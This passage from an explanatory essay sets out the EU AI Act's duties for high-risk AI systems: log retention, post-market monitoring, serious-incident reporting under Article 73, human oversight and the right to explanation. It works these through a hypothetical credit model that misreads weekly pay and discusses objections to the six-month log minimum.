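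Reviewers need to keep doing some of the work themselves to maintain their skills. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating staff and preserving their practical knowledge of the task. They also note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own view. A bank could address both problems by having each analyst use the original records to investigate a few payments a day, and revealing the AI system's decision only after the analyst has written down an answer.

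## The EU AI Act's duties to keep logs, monitor and report

A bank's analysts can check past decisions only if the bank still has the records. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, will require companies to keep such records for some AI systems, monitor how the systems perform and report serious failures. Many of the Act's requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk, which include AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing firms, notes. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed most of the requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028.

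### Who must do what

The Act calls an organisation that develops a system and sells it, or puts it into service under its own name, the provider. An organisation that uses the system is the deployer. A bank that builds its own credit model is both. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text, which divides the duties as follows:

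| Duty | Maker (provider) | User organisation (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs (Article 12) | Builds them into the system | None |
| Keeping logs (Articles 19 and 26) | At least six months, for logs it controls | At least six months, for logs it controls |
| Monitoring (Articles 72 and 26) | Collects and analyses data on performance | Monitors operation and passes information to the maker |
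| Serious incidents (Articles 73 and 26) | Reports to the regulator and investigates | Tells the maker at once, then the regulator |
| Explaining decisions (Article 86) | None | Explains them to affected people who ask |
| Oversight during use (Articles 14 and 26) | Designs the system so that people can oversee it | Assigns competent staff |

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation. The Act sets minimum contents only for the logs of systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as images of their faces. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who checked the result. Makers of other systems must work out for themselves what to log. A credit model's log might therefore leave out something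 reviewers need, such as the software version.

Article 72 requires the maker to collect and analyse performance data "actively and systematically", so waiting for complaints is not enough. Where relevant, the maker must also examine how its system interacts with other AI systems. Hospitals need this kind of analysis when one model's alerts change the outcomes that another model predicts.

The maker must base its monitoring on a written plan. The Commission was due to adopt binding rules on a template for these plans by February 2026. The amendment replaced these rules with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first of the new dates. Makers must still have a plan, but they can now fit it more closely to their own organisation. Regulators may find it harder to compare plans in different formats.

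An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The maker must report it as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or probably did. Article 73 also sets final deadlines, counted from when the maker or, where applicable, the user organisation becomes aware of the incident:

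| Type of incident | Final deadline |
|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" (a breach that harms people in several EU countries) | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The maker can send an incomplete report and finish it later. It must also investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the regulator before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. For AI medical devices, the Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental-rights law, since separate device rules cover deaths and injuries.

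According to AI CERTs, a certification company, Article 55 sets up a separate reporting channel for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, it usually reports serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national regulator.

### When the duties apply

The requirements for logs, human oversight and monitoring by user organisations apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as credit models, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices. The European Union said it postponed the requirements mainly because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their regulators.

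Articles 72, 73 and 86 are in a later chapter of the Act, and its general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change. But they concern high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk start on the later dates. The most practical reading is that companies will have these duties from the later dates too, although the amendment does not state this directly.

These duties will not apply to many existing systems. The Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the rules took effect for it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Makers can also keep selling new copies of it. Osborne Clarke's comparison shows that the amendment moved this cut-off along with the starting dates, so credit models launched in the 16 months after August 2026 can be exempt too. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. But a private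 lender could keep using a 2026 model without these duties as long as its design didn't change significantly, which gives the lender a reason to put off improvements.

Some of the systems in earlier cases would probably fall outside these duties even if they operated in Europe. Separate legislation covers road vehicles such as Waymo's taxis. When the Commission adopts rules under that legislation, it has to take account of the Act's requirements for logs and human oversight, but not those for monitoring and incident reports. The Act also excludes most research and testing before release, so it probably would not have covered the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

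### Why oversight during use is a separate duty

Article 14 covers human oversight while a system is running. The maker must design the system so that people can recognise anomalies, override or reverse its outputs, and stop it safely. The user organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Knight Capital's staff had an unreliable display and no ready way to stop the router. Better logs would have helped them understand the failure afterward but would not have reduced the loss.

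Live supervision cannot replace logs and monitoring either, because some faults are visible only across many cases. An employee who looks at one refused loan application may see nothing unusual. People also tend to defer to the system. The EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong. So a lender whose staff confirm every refusal still needs to review many refusals together.

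The duties overlap in one respect, because a reviewer who finds a wrongful refusal months later also needs someone with the authority to reverse it.

### A lender's eight months of wrong refusals

Suppose a lender starts using a software company's credit model in January 2028. On 1 March, an update makes the model read weekly pay as monthly pay, so an applicant who earns €600 a week appears to earn €600 a month instead of about €2,600. The lender wrongly refuses ten people a day until an employee notices the error on 1 November, for a total of 2,450 people.

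If the lender and the software company keep logs for only six months, they no longer have those from March and April. The missing logs cover 61 of the 245 days and 610 of the wrongful refusals. The companies will lose another day's logs every day until someone stops the deletion. The remaining logs will be of limited use unless they record the pay figure and whether it was weekly or monthly.

The lender may still have application forms from March. If the software company has kept the faulty version of the model, the lender could identify the people affected by running the forms through both that version and the corrected one. If the lender is a bank or another institution subject to EU financial governance rules, it must keep the logs with its other financial records, possibly for longer than six months.

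Whether anyone has to report the fault as a serious incident depends on whom it affected. A wrongly refused loan does not normally injure anyone or seriously damage property, so there may be no serious incident if the people paid weekly are a varied group. But if most of them are women or belong to an ethnic minority, the refusals may amount to discrimination that EU law prohibits, which would be a serious incident.

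If the lender recognises this on 1 November, it must tell the software company immediately and then the regulator. On a strict reading, the company must file its own report by 16 November, 15 days after the lender becomes aware. A report filed that day would be on time, even though it would arrive 260 days after the first wrongful refusal. If the lender cannot reach the company, the lender must file the report itself.

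Even if there was no discrimination, the software company would have to correct the model if it was too inaccurate to comply with the Act. But the regulator might never hear about it, because the duties to notify the regulator apply only if there is a serious incident or a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

An applicant should already know that the lender uses a high-risk AI system, because the lender must tell her. If she considers that the refusal has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 86 lets her ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. If the lender replies that it used an income of €600 a month, she will see the mistake at once. An applicant who got this answer in March could have exposed the fault more than seven months earlier. If the reply mentions only "insufficient income", she will learn little. Article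 86 does not specify whether the reply must include the income figure, and it sets no deadline. It also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

None of these articles gives her access to the logs or a right to have the decision reversed. They also do not require the lender, once it finds the fault, to contact the people it refused. She can complain under Article 85 to the regulator, which must take her complaint into account in its supervision. To get compensation, she would have to use other law, as people in Michigan did.

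### Objections to the rules

The six-month minimum for keeping logs is shorter than some of the delays in earlier cases. Michigan's agency took 22 months to stop its automatic fraud findings, and Two Sigma took well over a year to discover the altered models. The Act requires a longer period if the system's purpose calls for it, and a lender whose borrowers repay over three years could hardly argue that six months is long enough to judge its model. But the company first decides how long to keep the logs, and they may be gone by the time a regulator disagrees. Makers must keep technical documentation for ten years, but it describes how the model works and doesn't record individual decisions.

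A better rule would base the retention period on how long errors usually take to emerge and require companies to stop deleting logs as soon as someone reports a possible fault. The amendment has a similar provision that lets the AI Office order companies to retain data, but only for the systems the Office supervises.

Article 73 also leaves the first investigation to the maker, which may prefer an explanation that limits its liability. But the maker knows the system best and can usually correct it fastest. Regulators have stronger powers than the outside investigators had at OpenAI. They can demand logs, documentation and training data, and can obtain source code if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. Bodies that enforce equality law can ask the regulator to have a system tested. If a regulator has sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk,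 it must evaluate the system itself.

These powers answer much of the objection, but the required evaluation assesses whether the system complies with the Act, which may not reveal the root cause. Regulators will also need enough skilled staff to use their powers, and some member states were late in setting up a regulator.

The definition of a serious incident is narrow in some respects. It leaves out near misses, and it may leave out the fault at the lender, which wrongly refused loans to 2,450 people, if there was no discrimination. It does cover indirect harm, so an incident can count even if the harm came from a person acting on the system's wrong output. A much broader definition could overwhelm regulators with minor reports, much as false alarms can overwhelm staff who monitor AI agents.

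Guidance from the European Commission may settle some borderline cases. The Act required it by August 2025, but the Commission was still consulting on a draft that November. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the draft clarifies what makes an incident serious and how the duty to report fits with other reporting rules. Regulators could also ask makers for yearly totals of less serious faults, which would reveal patterns without a separate report for each one.

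Longer retention would cost more, though storage is a small part of the cost for a lender. A lender that receives 1,000 applications a day and logs 50 kilobytes for each would produce about 18 gigabytes of logs a year. AI agents can produce far more, as OpenAI's search of about 50 petabytes shows.

Privacy is a greater concern for the lender. Its logs contain people's incomes and debts, which a thief or a dishonest employee could misuse for as long as the lender keeps them. The Act allows data-protection law to set a different period from the six-month minimum. The lender can reduce the risk by replacing names with codes and storing the key separately. After six months, it could keep only the decision, the model version, the pay figure and whether that figure was weekly or monthly. That would be enough to find everyone affected in the example, but the next fault might involve information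 the lender had deleted. Keeping a small random sample of complete records for longer would help reviewers diagnose such a fault, though it would not identify everyone the lender had wrongly refused.
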